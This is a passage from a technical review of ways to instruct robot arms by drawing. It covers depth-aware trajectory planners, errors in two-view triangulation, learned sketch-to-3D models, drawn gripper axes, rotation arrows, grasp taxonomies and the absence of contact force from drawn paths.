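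A separate network, the depth encoder, turns the depth map into a set of features, which the system combines with the features of the colour image. The planner writes its trace as text, so ordinary training corrects it on only a few numbers per image, and Hwang and colleagues feared that the depth information would fade. They therefore added a small decoder that has to reconstruct the whole depth map from the depth features. With D as the measured map and D̂ as the reconstruction, the total loss is

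L = L_text + 0.1 × ‖D − D̂‖₁

where L_text is the usual loss for predicting text and the second term adds up the absolute errors over all the pixels.

Hwang and colleagues tested the planner on 148 pick-and-place recordings from DROID kept out of training. The table shows how often the predicted grasp and placement points fell within 5 cm of the true ones.

| Planner | Input | Grasp | Placement | Both |
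|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | Colour | 29.1% | 44.0% | 16.2% |
| RoboBrain 2.5 | Colour | 61.5% | 58.1% | 39.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B without new training | Colour | 0.7% | 9.5% | 0.7% |
| With trace training | Colour | 50.0% | 50.0% | 27.7% |
| With the depth encoder added | Colour and depth | 62.8% | 62.2% | 42.6% |
| With the reconstruction loss added | Colour and depth | 63.5% | 66.2% | 41.9% |

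Trace training and the depth encoder account for nearly all of the improvement. The reconstruction loss improved placement but lowered the combined score by one recording. At a looser tolerance of 10 cm, it raised the combined score from 62.8 to 65.5 percent. The full planner beat RoboBrain 2.5 by only four recordings at 5 cm, even though RoboBrain 2.5 had no depth map.

The system passes the trace to the policy by converting it into 3D points and adding them to the scene's point cloud. It labels these points so that the policy can distinguish the planned path from real surfaces. The policy uses a reduced version of the cloud to save computation, but the reduction keeps every point of the path.

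### Whether depth explains the improvement

Hwang and colleagues compared three versions of the same policy: one without guidance, one with HAMSTER's 2D paths and one with the new 3D paths. They tested them in Colosseum, a simulated benchmark that varies factors such as lighting, textures and object sizes, and on a real arm that pressed buttons, poured, and picked and placed objects.

| Guidance | Simulation, unperturbed | Simulation, average | Buttons | Pouring | Pick-and-place |
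|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.8% | 36.6% | 38 | 50 | 30 |
| 2D path | 49.5% | 38.8% | 60 | 45 | 46 |
| 3D path | 62.9% | 44.8% | 80 | 68 | 62 |

The real-robot figures are average scores out of 100, with credit for partial success. In the pouring task, reaching the cup, grasping it, carrying it and pouring each earn a quarter of the points, so a score of 68 does not mean that 68 percent of the pours succeeded. Each score is based on only 25 attempts, spread over five conditions.

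Hwang and colleagues conclude that 2D guidance harms the policy even in familiar conditions, because the unperturbed score fell from 53.8 to 49.5 percent with it. That drop is 12 of 275 simulated attempts, which could be due to chance. Li and colleagues had found the opposite on the same benchmark with a different policy, whose unperturbed success rose from 43 to 57 percent with 2D paths. The advantage of 3D over 2D paths is 37 attempts, which is less likely to be due to chance.

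The 2D version matched or beat the 3D version in some tests. When the simulation changed the table's appearance, the 2D version scored 42.3 percent and the 3D version 39.6 percent. When everything changed at once, both scored 7.2 percent. On the real robot, the 2D version was better at pressing buttons under combined changes, scoring 70 against 60.

Even where the 3D version is clearly better, the third coordinate may not be the reason. All three versions share the same policy design and demonstrations, but the two planners appear to differ in much more than their output. Li and colleagues built HAMSTER's planner on VILA-1.5-13b, an older VLM, and trained it on about 1.9 million examples. Hwang and colleagues built theirs on Qwen3-VL-8B and trained it on about 6.2 million. Their planner also takes a depth map as input, while HAMSTER's takes only colour images. Hwang and colleagues describe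 the 2D baseline only as HAMSTER, so they presumably used the original planner rather than rebuilding it with the newer model and data.

These differences could explain some of the pattern in the results. The 3D version's lead was largest under changed lighting, at 15.6 percentage points. Hwang and colleagues argue that a path in metres does not depend on how the scene looks. But a stronger VLM might also recognise objects better in unusual lighting, and a depth map changes much less than a colour image when the light dims. The special treatment of path points in the point cloud may also have helped, since a path painted onto the image has no separate points to label or protect.

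A fairer test would take the traces from the new planner, delete d, lift them by surface depth and leave everything else unchanged. Hwang and colleagues did not run this test. The closest evidence comes from Zhou and colleagues, who kept the VLM and training data the same and compared ways of obtaining depth. Their model solved 39 of 100 problems when it predicted depth along with the path. When one model drew a flat trace and a second added the depths, the pair solved 31, and replacing the second model with an oracle (normally a stand-in that supplies correct values) raised this only to 34. On a larger set of 800 problems, the figures were 42, 34 and 36 percent, in the same order. Predicting depth along with the path therefore seems to help planning, although no robot executed the paths in this comparison.

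### Remaining errors and missing quantities

Depth is hard to specify precisely with any of these methods. Users can type heights, but those in the study by Mehta and colleagues had trouble with them. With a VLM, users don't have to type heights, but the full 3D HAMSTER planner placed both ends of the path within 5 cm in only 62 of 148 recordings. Some of the misses were probably sideways errors or wrong objects rather than depth errors. The low-level policy therefore has to correct the path using what the camera shows.

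Errors of this size matter most when the instruction gives a distance. Zhou and colleagues asked a robot to water flowers while holding the can 1 to 5 cm above each one. The robot succeeded in 30 percent of attempts, even though software corrected the traces to make them physically feasible before the arm moved.

Even a perfect depth trace would supply only three of the nine numbers in the pouring task, and not the tilt of the cup. In 3D HAMSTER, the policy learns the tilt from 144 recorded pouring demonstrations. RoboTracer leaves orientation to a motion planner, which Zhou and colleagues say works less well for tasks with a lot of rotation. A trace also omits force, so one that ends on a button looks the same whether the gripper should touch the button lightly or press it hard.

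## Drawing the same motion in two or more views

A second camera can supply depth without anyone typing in heights or a model estimating them. The user draws the motion on one photograph, then again on a photograph taken from another position. Each point in a drawing places the gripper somewhere along a ray from the camera that took the photograph. Triangulation calculates where the rays from two matching points meet, which is where the gripper should go.

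Let C₁ and C₂ be the positions of the two calibrated cameras, and let r₁ and r₂ be the directions of the rays. Software looks for distances s₁ and s₂ that satisfy

C₁ + s₁r₁ = C₂ + s₂r₂

There are three equations here, one for each dimension of the room, but only two unknowns, so two rays usually miss each other slightly. Rays from hand-drawn points almost always do. A common solution is to use the midpoint of the shortest line between the rays.

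### How a slip of the pen affects depth

Suppose two cameras face the same way and stand side by side, a distance B apart (the baseline). A gripper at depth Z appears at different places in the two pictures, and the difference, called the disparity, is d = fB/Z pixels, where f is the focal length in pixels. With f = 600, a baseline of 10 cm and a gripper 1 m away, the disparity is 60 pixels. If the user's pen slips sideways by 10 pixels in one picture, the disparity becomes 50 or 70, and the calculated depth becomes 1.20 m or 0.86 m.

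Jiang, Holzel and colleagues (2026), in *Fisheye Stereo Vision*, derive the usual approximation for small errors by differentiating the disparity:

ΔZ ≈ Z²Δd/(fB)

For the 10-pixel slip, this gives an error of 17 cm. A baseline of 50 cm would reduce it to 3.3 cm. Because Z is squared, the error quadruples when the gripper is twice as far away.

Many depth cameras use the same principle. They are accurate even with a short baseline because software matches the two pictures much more precisely than a person can draw. *Intel RealSense Stereoscopic Depth Cameras* (2017) puts the matching error at about 0.1 pixels, a hundredth of the slip in the example.

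If the second camera views the gripper from the side, the depth that the front camera can't record appears as left-right distance in the side image. A 10-pixel drawing error there moves the gripper by only 1 × 10/600 m, or 1.7 cm.

| Cameras, with the gripper 1 m away | Depth error from 0.1 pixels | Depth error from 10 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Side by side, 10 cm apart | 1.7 mm | 17 cm |
| Side by side, 50 cm apart | 0.3 mm | 3.3 cm |
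| At right angles | 0.2 mm | 1.7 cm |

The cameras don't have to be at 90 degrees to each other. If the rays meet at an angle φ, a sideways error e in one ray moves the meeting point by e/sin φ along the other ray. An error of 1.7 cm becomes 9.6 cm at 10 degrees, but only 2.4 cm at 45 degrees.

Careful drawing can't correct a calibration error. If the software has a camera's direction wrong by one degree, all of that camera's rays are off by one degree, which has about the same effect as drawing the entire stroke 10 pixels out of place.

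### Deciding which points belong together

Triangulation works on pairs of points, so the software has to decide which points on the two strokes correspond. This is easier with photographs of real objects, because software can look for places that resemble each other, such as the handle of a cup that appears in both. The geometry also narrows the search. The ray through a point in one picture appears as a line in the other, called the epipolar line, and the matching point must lie on it. *3D Edge Sketch from Multiview Images* (2025) describes an earlier method that pairs pieces of edges across photographs if they fall within a narrow band around this line.

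A stroke has no handle or texture to match between views, so the epipolar line is often the only clue to which points correspond. Suppose a front camera and a side camera are level with the gripper and far enough away that we can ignore perspective. The epipolar lines are then horizontal, so a point 10 cm above the table in one view must also be 10 cm above it in the other. While the gripper lifts a cup, it passes each height once, so each point has only one possible match. When it carries the cup across at a constant height, the whole stroke in the side view lies on one epipolar line, so a point in the front view could match any point on that stroke.

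Different horizontal motions can produce the same pair of drawings. If the gripper moves in a horizontal circle 20 cm wide, its path appears as a straight 20 cm segment in both the front and side views. So does a diagonal move that covers 20 cm sideways and 20 cm forward. If the software pairs points between the two drawings wrongly, it can reconstruct the circle as the diagonal, and the rays will still meet exactly.

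Timing distinguishes the two motions. On the circle, the gripper reaches the end of one segment when it is in the middle of the other, while on the diagonal it reaches the ends of both together. But the user then has to draw both views at matching speeds, which can be awkward. Suppose the gripper should move 30 cm to the right and then 30 cm away from the front camera. The front view shows only the first move, and the side view shows only the second. To keep the drawings synchronized, the user would have to hold the pen still for half of each drawing. If the software pairs points by how far along each stroke they lie, the gripper moves diagonally straight to the endpoint.

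People also find it hard to draw the same shape twice. *Epipolar methods for multi-view sketching* (Karpenko, Hughes and Raskar, 2004) describes a program for modelling curved shapes such as animal tails. The user drew a curve, rotated the view and redrew it, with epipolar lines on the screen as a guide. The program matched each piece of the new stroke to the next epipolar line it crossed. This worked for gentle curves, but it failed when a user tried to stretch a flat spiral into a three-dimensional one, because the program couldn't determine which point belonged to which line.

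Better matching would not have solved everything. Users had a clear shape in mind when they drew the first view, but as soon as they rotated the view, they saw a different shape from the one they intended and had to repair it. Karpenko and colleagues found that views nearly at right angles worked best. They also asked whether software could treat the two drawings as evidence about the shape, rather than as constraints it must satisfy exactly.

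### Diagrammatic Teaching: strokes as a distribution

*Instructing Robots by Sketching* takes this approach to robot motion, under the name Diagrammatic Teaching. The user draws several strokes on each of two photographs. In one experiment, Carnegie Mellon University's *Teaching Robots To Move by Sketching Trajectories* explains, the researchers drew three per photograph. Every point on a stroke has a time between 0 (the start) and 1 (the end). The software then

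1. estimates how likely the gripper is to be at each pixel at each time, separately for the two views,
2. traces rays from both cameras through the likely pixels for the same time,
3. keeps sample points on the two sets of rays that lie within a set distance of each other,
4. fits a smooth path to these points, with a spread that shows how much the position can vary.

The path has the form

ξ(t) = w₁φ₁(t) + w₂φ₂(t) + … + w_Mφ_M(t)

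where each φ is a bell-shaped function centred on a different time and each w is a set of three weights, one per dimension. The weights are random variables, so the software can produce an average path or draw new variations. It can also adjust w₁ to make a path begin at the gripper's current position.

Averaging several strokes helps cancel out random slips. If the slips are independent, averaging three strokes reduces a typical error from 10 pixels to about 6. Averaging can't correct a mistake the user makes every time, such as drawing an arc too high in one of the views.

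The researchers tested the method in three simulated scenes. They collected strokes drawn on three camera views, fitted paths to two of the views and compared the result with the strokes in the third. They used the Fréchet distance, which is roughly the largest gap between two curves when one matches their points in order. The average path missed the held-out strokes by 3.1 percent of the image width in a tabletop scene, 3.9 percent with a box and 5.3 percent with a shelf. A straight line between the correct endpoints missed by 7.4 percent with the box and 9.7 percent with the shelf. On a picture 640 pixels wide, with a focal length of 600 pixels and the gripper 1 m away, the method's errors would be 3 to 6 cm. Some of this error probably comes from inconsistency between the user's own drawings.

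The researchers used the method to teach a real robot arm to push a box off a table, tip a box and drop an object into a cup. With the arm mounted on a four-legged robot, they taught the combined robot to close a drawer and drop an object into a box. They give no success rates for these tasks, and none of the tasks requires the robot to pick anything up. In both dropping tasks, the gripper already holds the object, and Carnegie Mellon University says the team programmed the gripper to open at the end of the path.

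### Sketch-to-Skill: learning to combine two drawings

*Sketch-to-Skill* replaces explicit triangulation with a neural network, the sketch-to-3D generator. The software copies each of the user's two strokes onto a blank 64 × 64 pixel image, with a green dot at the start and a red dot at the end. One part of the network compresses each image into 32 numbers. Another part turns the 64 numbers from both images into 20 control points in 3D space, which define a smooth curve called a B-spline.

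The network learns from recorded motions and their projections into both views, so nobody has to write a rule for matching points. The researchers trained it on 22,000 simulated motions for the simulated tasks and about 85 recordings for the real arm. They slightly distorted some of the sketches and motions to prepare the network for drawings that don't quite agree. The network receives no camera positions and learns the camera arrangement from the data, so moving a camera would presumably require new training.

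When two different motions produce the same pair of sketches, the motion the network outputs depends only on its training data. The start and end dots would distinguish a full circle from a diagonal, but not a clockwise circle from an anticlockwise one. Colouring the stroke by time could show the direction. In an assembly task where the stroke overlapped itself, colouring it from green to red reduced the generator's path error from 0.238 to 0.153.

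The generated curve is only the beginning of the robot's training. The arm follows it without correcting its course and records what happens, and behaviour cloning turns these recordings into a first policy. The robot then improves by reinforcement learning, trying actions and receiving a reward of 1 when it completes the task. The sketches guide this stage in two ways:

- At each step, the robot compares the action suggested by the first policy with one from the policy it is still learning, and takes whichever it expects to earn more reward.
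- A separate network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that a movement came from a sketch. The software adds λ log D to the reward, a penalty that grows as the movement looks less like the sketched ones.

The weight λ has to be small. Values from 0.005 to 0.1 worked about equally well, but 0.5 gave much worse results, perhaps because the robot then copied the errors in the drawings too closely.

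In simulation, the system learned tasks such as pressing a button, closing a box, pushing a coffee cup and moving a can into a bin. *Sketch-to-Skill* reports about 96 percent of the performance that a similar learning method achieved with teleoperated demonstrations, and about 170 percent more than reinforcement learning without any demonstrations. (For these simulated tasks, the description of the experiments attributes the demonstrations to an expert policy, not to a human operator.)

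The 96 percent figure measures the whole training process, not the accuracy of the 3D paths. Behaviour cloning alone did worse with sketches than with high-quality demonstrations, and reinforcement learning closed most of the gap. The same happened in two of the three tasks on a real arm.

| Task on the real arm | After behaviour cloning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Press a button | 80% | About 80% |
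| Press a toaster's lever | 60% | About 90% |
| Move bread from the toaster to a plate | 36% | About 80% |

The bread task took up to 30,000 practice steps, or about 67 minutes of motion at 7.5 commands per second, not counting the time a person spent putting the objects back after each attempt. The 85 real recordings used to train the generator came from teleoperation. University of Maryland's *UMD Researchers Sketch Out Path to Smarter Robots* (2025) says that the real robot succeeded without any need for teleoperation, which is true only of teaching a new task once the generator exists.

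### Models that draw both views

In the user study by Mehta and colleagues, people's two drawings were often misaligned. A VLM can draw both views together, which makes it easier to keep them consistent. In *Cross-Modal Instructions for Robot Motion Generation*, a person annotates an example image with lines and words, and a reasoning model, OpenAI's o3, draws the motion for a new scene. The model produces two lists of pixels of equal length, one for each view, and the software matches the pixels in order and triangulates each pair.

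The lists also have to refer to the right places. A smaller VLM, Molmo, locates important points such as the centre of a button before o3 draws. With this help, the system pressed a button in 95 percent of simulated attempts and put a basketball through a hoop in 90 percent. Without it, the figures were 30 percent and zero. Inserting a block onto a peg remained difficult and succeeded in 25 percent of attempts.

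Huang and colleagues tested whether the views need to agree. Their VLM receives both images together and learns to mark the same 3D waypoints in each. On ten kinds of simulated task that the model had not seen in training, this approach succeeded in 64 percent of attempts. When they trained the model on separate views and had it process each image independently, success fell to 22 percent. A person who finishes one drawing before starting the other faces a similar problem, but can remember the intended motion.

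Changing the camera positions after training did less harm. The larger of two shifts lowered success from 64 to 58 percent. Triangulation takes the camera positions as an input, so the software can account for a change if it is given the new positions.

### What another view cannot add

Two views solve much of the depth problem, but the systems still need other sources for most of the remaining quantities.

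| System | Gripper opening | Orientation | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Instructing Robots by Sketching* | Programmed separately | Not part of the fitted path | Relative pace only |
| *Sketch-to-Skill* | Learned by trial and error | Fixed on the real arm | Set by the learned policy |
| *Cross-Modal Instructions for Robot Motion Generation* | Chosen by the reasoning model | Chosen by the reasoning model | Order of points only |
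| Huang and colleagues, direct execution | Predicted with the waypoints | Fixed, pointing down | Set by the motion planner |

The fixed orientation limits what a robot can do. Huang and colleagues also gave their waypoints to π₀, a general-purpose robot policy that can choose orientations itself. On five basic tasks with a real arm, π₀ succeeded in 66 percent of attempts with the waypoints and 22 percent without them. Following the waypoints directly with a fixed grasp succeeded in 46 percent. The results suggest that the waypoints and the policy each supplied something the other lacked. But π₀ also corrected the motion as it went, so orientation may not explain all of its advantage over the fixed grasp.

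Adding cameras can reduce errors and show parts of the path that an object hides from the other cameras. But each new view only adds another ray through the same point, so the result is still a position with three coordinates.

Turning the gripper about its own centre leaves the stroke unchanged in every view, just as in a single view. Software could infer part of the orientation from the path by assuming that the gripper points along it. That would fix two of the gripper's three angles, but the gripper could still roll about the line like a drill bit. The assumption is also often wrong, since a gripper that carries a cup sideways may point straight down the whole way.

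Speed is missing for a similar reason. A 3-second motion and a 30-second motion can follow the same path, and so produce the same strokes from every angle. Scaling time to run from 0 to 1 preserves the relative pace but not the duration. Force is missing from every view too, because pressing harder on a rigid surface doesn't move the gripper.

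## Gripper orientation and type of grasp

The user's stroke to the bowl looks the same whether the cup travels upright, on its side or upside down. The stroke's direction is a poor guide to the gripper's rotation, because on a single image it gives only one of the gripper's three angles, and grippers often face away from where they are going. For example, a gripper opening a drawer points at the drawer while moving backwards.

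### What drawn axes determine

The user could also draw which way the gripper faces. A gripper has three perpendicular axes. The approach axis runs from the wrist out between the fingertips, and the closing axis runs from one finger to the other. Any two axes fix the third, so two drawn lines might seem enough.

To check this, we can treat the camera as distant, so that its rays are nearly parallel. An axis of length 1 that extends x to the right, y down the picture and z away from the viewer then appears as the flat line

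s × (x, y)

where s is the length in pixels of an axis that lies parallel to the image. With f = 600, a 10 cm axis one metre from the camera has s = 60.

If the user draws only the direction of the approach axis, the line gives its angle α in the image. The axis has the form

(cos φ cos α, cos φ sin α, sin φ)

where φ is the tilt away from the viewer, which could be anything from −90 to 90 degrees. The gripper can also roll about the axis, so two of the three angles are still free.

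The length of the line can narrow this down, because an axis looks shorter as it tilts towards or away from the camera. Its drawn length is s cos φ, so 42 pixels out of a possible 60 means a tilt of 45 degrees. But the cosine is the same for 45 and −45 degrees, so the axis could point either away from the camera or towards it. If the camera is tilted 45 degrees downwards, a 42-pixel line running down the image fits both a gripper reaching for the cup from directly above and a level gripper reaching from behind the cup, with its fingertips pointing towards the camera. Perspective would make the first line about 40 pixels long and the second about 46, but that difference is too small to rely on in a freehand drawing.

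People would also find it hard to draw the length accurately. If the full length is 60 pixels, a line of 58 pixels means a tilt of 15 degrees. The program would have to show the full length as a guide, perhaps as a circle around the contact point.

Now let the user draw the closing axis as well, again with its length. Write the approach axis as (p, a) and the closing axis as (q, b), where p and q are the drawn lines divided by s, and a and b are the parts that point away from the viewer. The lengths give the sizes of a and b but not their signs:

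a = ±√(1 − |p|²), b = ±√(1 − |q|²)

The axes are perpendicular, so p·q + ab = 0. This fixes the product ab, so if a changes sign, b must too. Two rotations remain, and their approach and closing axes are mirror images in depth. The two rotations coincide if both axes are parallel to the image. The two lines supply four numbers, but a rotation has only three degrees of freedom, so hand-drawn lines will rarely satisfy the equation exactly, and software has to search for the rotation that comes closest to matching them.

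Drawing the third axis with its positive end labelled picks out one rotation. This axis is the cross product of the other two, so both of its image coordinates reverse when a and b change sign. In the cup example, if the closing axis runs from left to right, the third axis runs 42 pixels down the picture for the grasp from above and 42 pixels up for the grasp from behind. The closing axis needs a label too, even though the two fingers are usually interchangeable, because reversing it also reverses the third axis.

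| What the user draws | What is still open |
|---|---|
| The stroke alone | All three angles |
| One axis, direction only | Two angles |
| One axis with its length | The roll, and a choice of two tilts |
| Two axes, directions only | One angle |
| Two axes with their lengths | A choice of two mirrored rotations |
| Two axes with their lengths, and a labelled third | Nothing |

### CrayonRobo: two axes without lengths

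*CrayonRobo* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to read drawn axes. The user marks an image for each important moment of a task, such as the grasp. A blue dot shows the contact point, a red line shows the gripper's approach axis (its z-axis), and a green line shows its y-axis, perpendicular to the z-axis. A yellow line can show which way to move after contact. A depth camera provides the dot's 3D position.

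The software converts each line to a unit vector and adds it to the text that the model receives, so the text contains no lengths. The lines in the image still have lengths, but users only have to get the directions right. This corresponds to the fourth row of the table. If the two lines are an angle γ apart in the image, and φ and χ are the tilts of the two axes, perpendicularity requires

tan φ × tan χ = −cos γ

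If the lines are 60 degrees apart, the red axis could tilt 45 degrees away from the viewer and the green one 27 degrees towards them, or the red 27 degrees away and the green 45 degrees towards. The model has to choose between these and all the rotations in between from the object's appearance, such as the slant of a cupboard door.

It learned to do so from about 10,000 successful simulated interactions with objects such as drawers, doors and laptop lids. Training penalised the model for text that did not match the true 3D directions, for predicted axes that were not perpendicular, and for predicted axes that did not line up with the drawn lines when projected back onto the image. Under the distant-camera approximation, the last penalty is zero for every rotation in the family above, so it can't help the model choose between them. The perpendicularity penalty helped most with unfamiliar kinds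 of object, where it raised success from 57 to 70 percent. Adding the projection penalty raised this to 72 percent.

Li, Xu and colleagues then measured how much each mark contributed. In these simulated tests, a gripper without an arm had to move part of an object by a set distance.

| Marks | Familiar kinds of object | New kinds of object |
|---|---|---|
| Contact point only | 42% | 37% |
| With the red axis | 55% | 50% |
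| With the red and green axes | 70% | 68% |
| With the movement direction too | 74% | 72% |

The two axes together added about 30 percentage points. The first row shows how well the model guessed an orientation without them. AnyGrasp, a general-purpose program that proposes grasps from camera data, did somewhat worse at the same contact points, with 35 and 31 percent.

The researchers also built their own copy of Gu and colleagues' RT-Trajectory, whose code was not public. It succeeded in 57 percent of attempts with familiar kinds of object and 52 percent with new ones. According to Li, Xu and colleagues, it captured positions well, but its rotations were not precise enough. Rotation is fairly easy to predict in pick-and-place tasks, where most grasps look alike, but doors and lids require many different grasps. The copy used a different network and much less data than the original, so its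 scores are weak evidence about RT-Trajectory itself.

Random errors of 10 or 20 percent in the directions of the lines made little difference to the model's success, but errors of 30 or 40 percent lowered it. A real arm succeeded in 32 of 40 attempts with hand-drawn marks, and in 29 when GPT-4 chose the lines from 32 evenly spaced candidates.

An axis that points straight at the camera is a harder case, because it shrinks to a dot and has no direction to draw. Li, Xu and colleagues suggest tilting it slightly so that a line appears. The training data included such cases, but the direction of that line is mostly arbitrary. Once the software discards the line's length, the line has the same text description as one for an axis that does lie across the picture.

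To turn a knob, the user marks two images, one with the gripper's orientation at contact and the other with its orientation after the turn. These marks don't specify the rotation between the two orientations, because a quarter turn clockwise and three quarters of a turn anticlockwise end in the same position.

### Setting the angles with sliders

Mehta and colleagues' L2D2 has sliders that let the user set the gripper's orientation at chosen points on the stroke without drawing any axes. Each slider controls one direction of rotation. People find it hard to picture these rotations on a still photograph, so L2D2 shows a 3D model of the gripper that turns as the sliders move. Three angles can describe any orientation, so the sliders can express rotations that would be invisible or ambiguous as lines on the image.

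The software interpolates each angle linearly between the chosen points. For scooping, the user sets the spoon's starting and ending angles, and the interpolation produces the scooping motion. For pouring, the user has to add a third setting just before the bowl to keep the cup upright until then. Otherwise, a cup that starts upright and ends tilted 90 degrees would already be tilted 45 degrees halfway across the table.

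Interpolating three separate angles can also produce a motion that isn't apparent from the start and end orientations. Suppose a cup should turn halfway round while staying upright. The user can set the vertical-axis slider to 180 degrees or, if the sliders reach that far, set the other two to 180 degrees each. Both choices give the same final orientation, so the 3D gripper looks the same. But halfway along the stroke, the cup is upright with the first choice and on its side with the second.

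The user study included a scooping task, with half the score for reaching into the bowl and half for turning the spoon. L2D2 did significantly better than two other drawing methods that had no rotation input, and about as well as teleoperation. The sliders probably contributed, but Mehta and colleagues did not test them separately. L2D2 also had physical demonstrations that included the rotation. It beat the same two methods at dropping a block in a bin too, a task that should depend much less on orientation.

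### Drawing the turn itself

A curved arrow is a more natural way to show a turn. Li, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Visual Instruction*, call their set of hand-drawn symbols RoVI. A circle marks the part of the object to turn, and an arrow shows how far to turn it. (RoVI also uses colours to separate the steps of a task.) The software finds points along the arrow, uses a depth camera to place them in the room, and calculates the angle between neighbouring points as seen from the centre of rotation c:

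θ = arccos(v₁·v₂/(|v₁||v₂|))

where v₁ and v₂ are the vectors from c to the two points. If one point lies directly to the right of the centre and the other directly above it, the angle is 90 degrees.

The measured depths can distort this angle. Suppose the user draws a quarter-turn arrow around a knob that sticks out 3 cm from a panel. If the centre lies on the face of the knob and the arrow's points land on the panel, one 4 cm to the right of the centre and the other 4 cm above it, the vectors are (4, 0, 3) and (0, 4, 3). The formula then gives 69 degrees instead of 90.

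An arccosine is always between 0 and 180 degrees, so the formula doesn't distinguish clockwise from anticlockwise. The direction has to come from the order of the points or from the VLM that interprets the drawing. The formula also gives only the angle, not the axis to turn about. The axis is obvious for a knob that faces the camera. A user could also draw an arc on a side view to show the tilt of a pouring cup, but from directly above, the cup tips in depth, so its motion doesn't look like an arc.

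The arrow shows how the gripper should turn after it grasps an object, but the circle doesn't show how to grasp it. AnyGrasp proposes grasps, and the software uses the one nearest the drawn point, so a user who circles the top of a cup could get a grasp from above or from the side.

The VLM also has to recognise the symbol as a rotation. Li, Gong and colleagues compared casual drawings with neater ones that used tidy circles and triangular arrowheads. GPT-4o's task descriptions and plans were correct for 20 percent of the casual rotation drawings and all of the neat ones, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's were correct for all of the casual drawings and 60 percent of the neat ones. Newer models may do better, and the test did not measure how accurately the robot turned objects.

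### Grasp rectangles

In an earlier approach, the user's sketch chose the object and software chose the grasp. Lin, Cheang and colleagues (2022), in *I Know What You Draw*, had users draw the object they wanted, such as a banana, on a blank background. A network found the matching object in the camera image and placed a rectangle on it, described by five numbers:

(x, y, w, h, θ)

The point (x, y) is the centre of the grasp, w is the gripper's opening, h is the width of its fingers, and θ is the rectangle's angle in the image.

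This format only allows rotation within the image plane. With a camera looking straight down, that is enough to line up the fingers across a screwdriver on the table, but not to approach a cup from the side. The network chooses among 18 angles, 10 degrees apart, so rounding adds an error of up to 5 degrees. The angles only need to cover half a turn because a two-fingered gripper holds an object the same way when rotated by 180 degrees.

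A Baxter robot used these rectangles to pick objects out of clutter and succeeded in 77 of 120 attempts. In 38 of the 43 failures, the rectangle was wrong before the arm moved. Lin and colleagues don't count wrong angles separately from wrong objects, but much of the difficulty was in identifying one object among several that partly covered each other.

The rectangle specifies how wide the gripper should open, which a stroke or a drawn axis does not. But the user doesn't draw the rectangle, so they can't choose the opening or the angle. A program could let them control both by adjusting the rectangle by hand.

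### One contact mark, many grasps

A user who has set the orientation may still have to choose a type of grasp. *The GRASP Taxonomy* defines a grasp as any posture in which one hand can hold an object securely, "irrespective of the hand orientation" (quoted in *Taxonomy based analysis of force exchanges during object grasping and manipulation*). For example, a hand can pinch a pen or wrap its fingers around it, and it can do either from above or from the side.

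Even for a simple gripper with two fingers, one dot can stand for several grasps. Suppose the dot is near the top of a mug 8 cm wide. The gripper could come down over the rim, with one finger inside the mug and one outside, and open only a little wider than the wall. It could hold the mug across its full width, which would need an opening of more than 8 cm. Or it could ignore the dot's exact position and take the handle. All three might lift the mug, but the first puts a finger in the water, and the second may put the gripper in the way when the robot tips the mug over the bowl.

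How wide the gripper opens matters during the approach, because a fully open gripper can knock over whatever stands next to the mug. An open/close button doesn't specify the final width, but the fingers stop when they meet the object. The side the gripper approaches from also matters if the mug has a handle, but not for a plain round cup, which looks the same from every side. Some of the missing numbers therefore matter for one object but not for another.

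Human hands have many more options. Feix, Romero and colleagues (2016), in *The GRASP Taxonomy of Human Grasp Types*, collected the grasps that earlier researchers had described and arranged them into 33 types, using four properties:

- which surfaces of the hand press against each other,
- which fingers work together as a unit,
- whether the grasp is for power, for precision or in between,
- where the thumb is.

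*Cognitive vision system for control of dexterous prosthetic hands* gives simple examples of types of grasp. A bottle is held between the palm and the fingers, a key between the thumb and the side of the index finger, and a pin between the fingertips. The paper also divides each type by how wide the hand opens, which the user would have to choose separately.

No single object allows all 33 types, and some of the differences are small. The list shrinks to 17 if we ignore the object's shape and size, according to *A Survey of Multifingered Robotic Manipulation*. *A preliminary investigation on the utility of temporal features of Force Myography* treats two of the 33 types, the tripod and the lateral tripod, as one because the fingers are in the same positions and only the hand's orientation differs. It also cites recordings of two machinists and two housekeepers, in which seven types made up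 more than half of all grasps. A drawing program could offer a short menu of common types, but judging by those recordings, the menu might leave out a large share of everyday grasps.

The categories for such a menu would need some thought. *A quantitative taxonomy of human hand grasps* compared grasps using measurements of muscle activity and hand movement, and found little support for the familiar division into power and precision grasps. Grouping grasps by which fingers work together fitted the measurements much better.

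A dot on the image leaves out even more when the robot hand has several fingers. The hand in *DexLink Hand* (2026) can form all 33 grasp types and has 16 degrees of freedom, meaning 16 independent ways for its joints to move. If we count one number for each, plus six for the hand's position and orientation, a full description needs 22 numbers. A two-fingered gripper needs seven, and the dot supplies two in either case.

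Users don't have to set every joint. *Dexonomy* (2025) describes software that starts from one template for each of the 33 types and works out how a robot hand can apply it to a given object. Many earlier programs could produce only a few types, such as fingertip grasps, or didn't let the user request a particular type. Specifying the place with a dot, the orientation with axes and the type by name would narrow the choice of grasp a great deal, but none of the drawing systems above offers all three. Leaving the choice of type to a VLM is risky for now, since *OmniDexVLG* (2025) reports that current models confuse similar types when they interpret how a hand holds an object.

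A grasp type also describes only part of what a hand does. Feix and colleagues included only static grasps, in which the object stays still relative to the hand. Someone who picks up a pencil usually shifts it between their fingers before writing. To do the same, a robot hand would need a sequence of finger positions, and a dot or a stroke shows none of them.

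## Contact force and stiffness

Suppose a robot scrapes dried food off a glass table twice, following the same line with the scraper at the same angle. A light push cleans the glass, but a heavy one scratches it. The two paths are almost identical because glass hardly deforms. Even a perfect three-dimensional path with all three gripper angles would omit force, because force, unlike depth and orientation, is not part of the path.

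*DexForce* (2025) describes the same problem in kinesthetic teaching. When an operator presses a robot's finger against an object, the recorded fingertip position stays the same however hard they press, so the system needs separate force sensors. *CoRI* (2025), which explains a robot's plans to people it will touch, marks waypoints on images but lists the forces between them as text, and only that text indicates that the robot plans to make contact.

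Drawings on a camera image leave out contact force, and this changes the result. In *Generation Drawing/Grinding Trajectoy Based on Hierarchical CVAE* (2021), a robot ground strokes into a metal plate using a model that generated a contact force along with each position and speed. Without the generated force, the strokes did not reproduce the differences in touch that the model had learned.

HAMSTER's flat paths omit force, and Li and colleagues suggest that a learned format might one day replace them. Even with these paths, their robot could wipe surfaces and press buttons. The low-level policy must have supplied the pressure, presumably from what it had learned in demonstrations.

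### How distance becomes force

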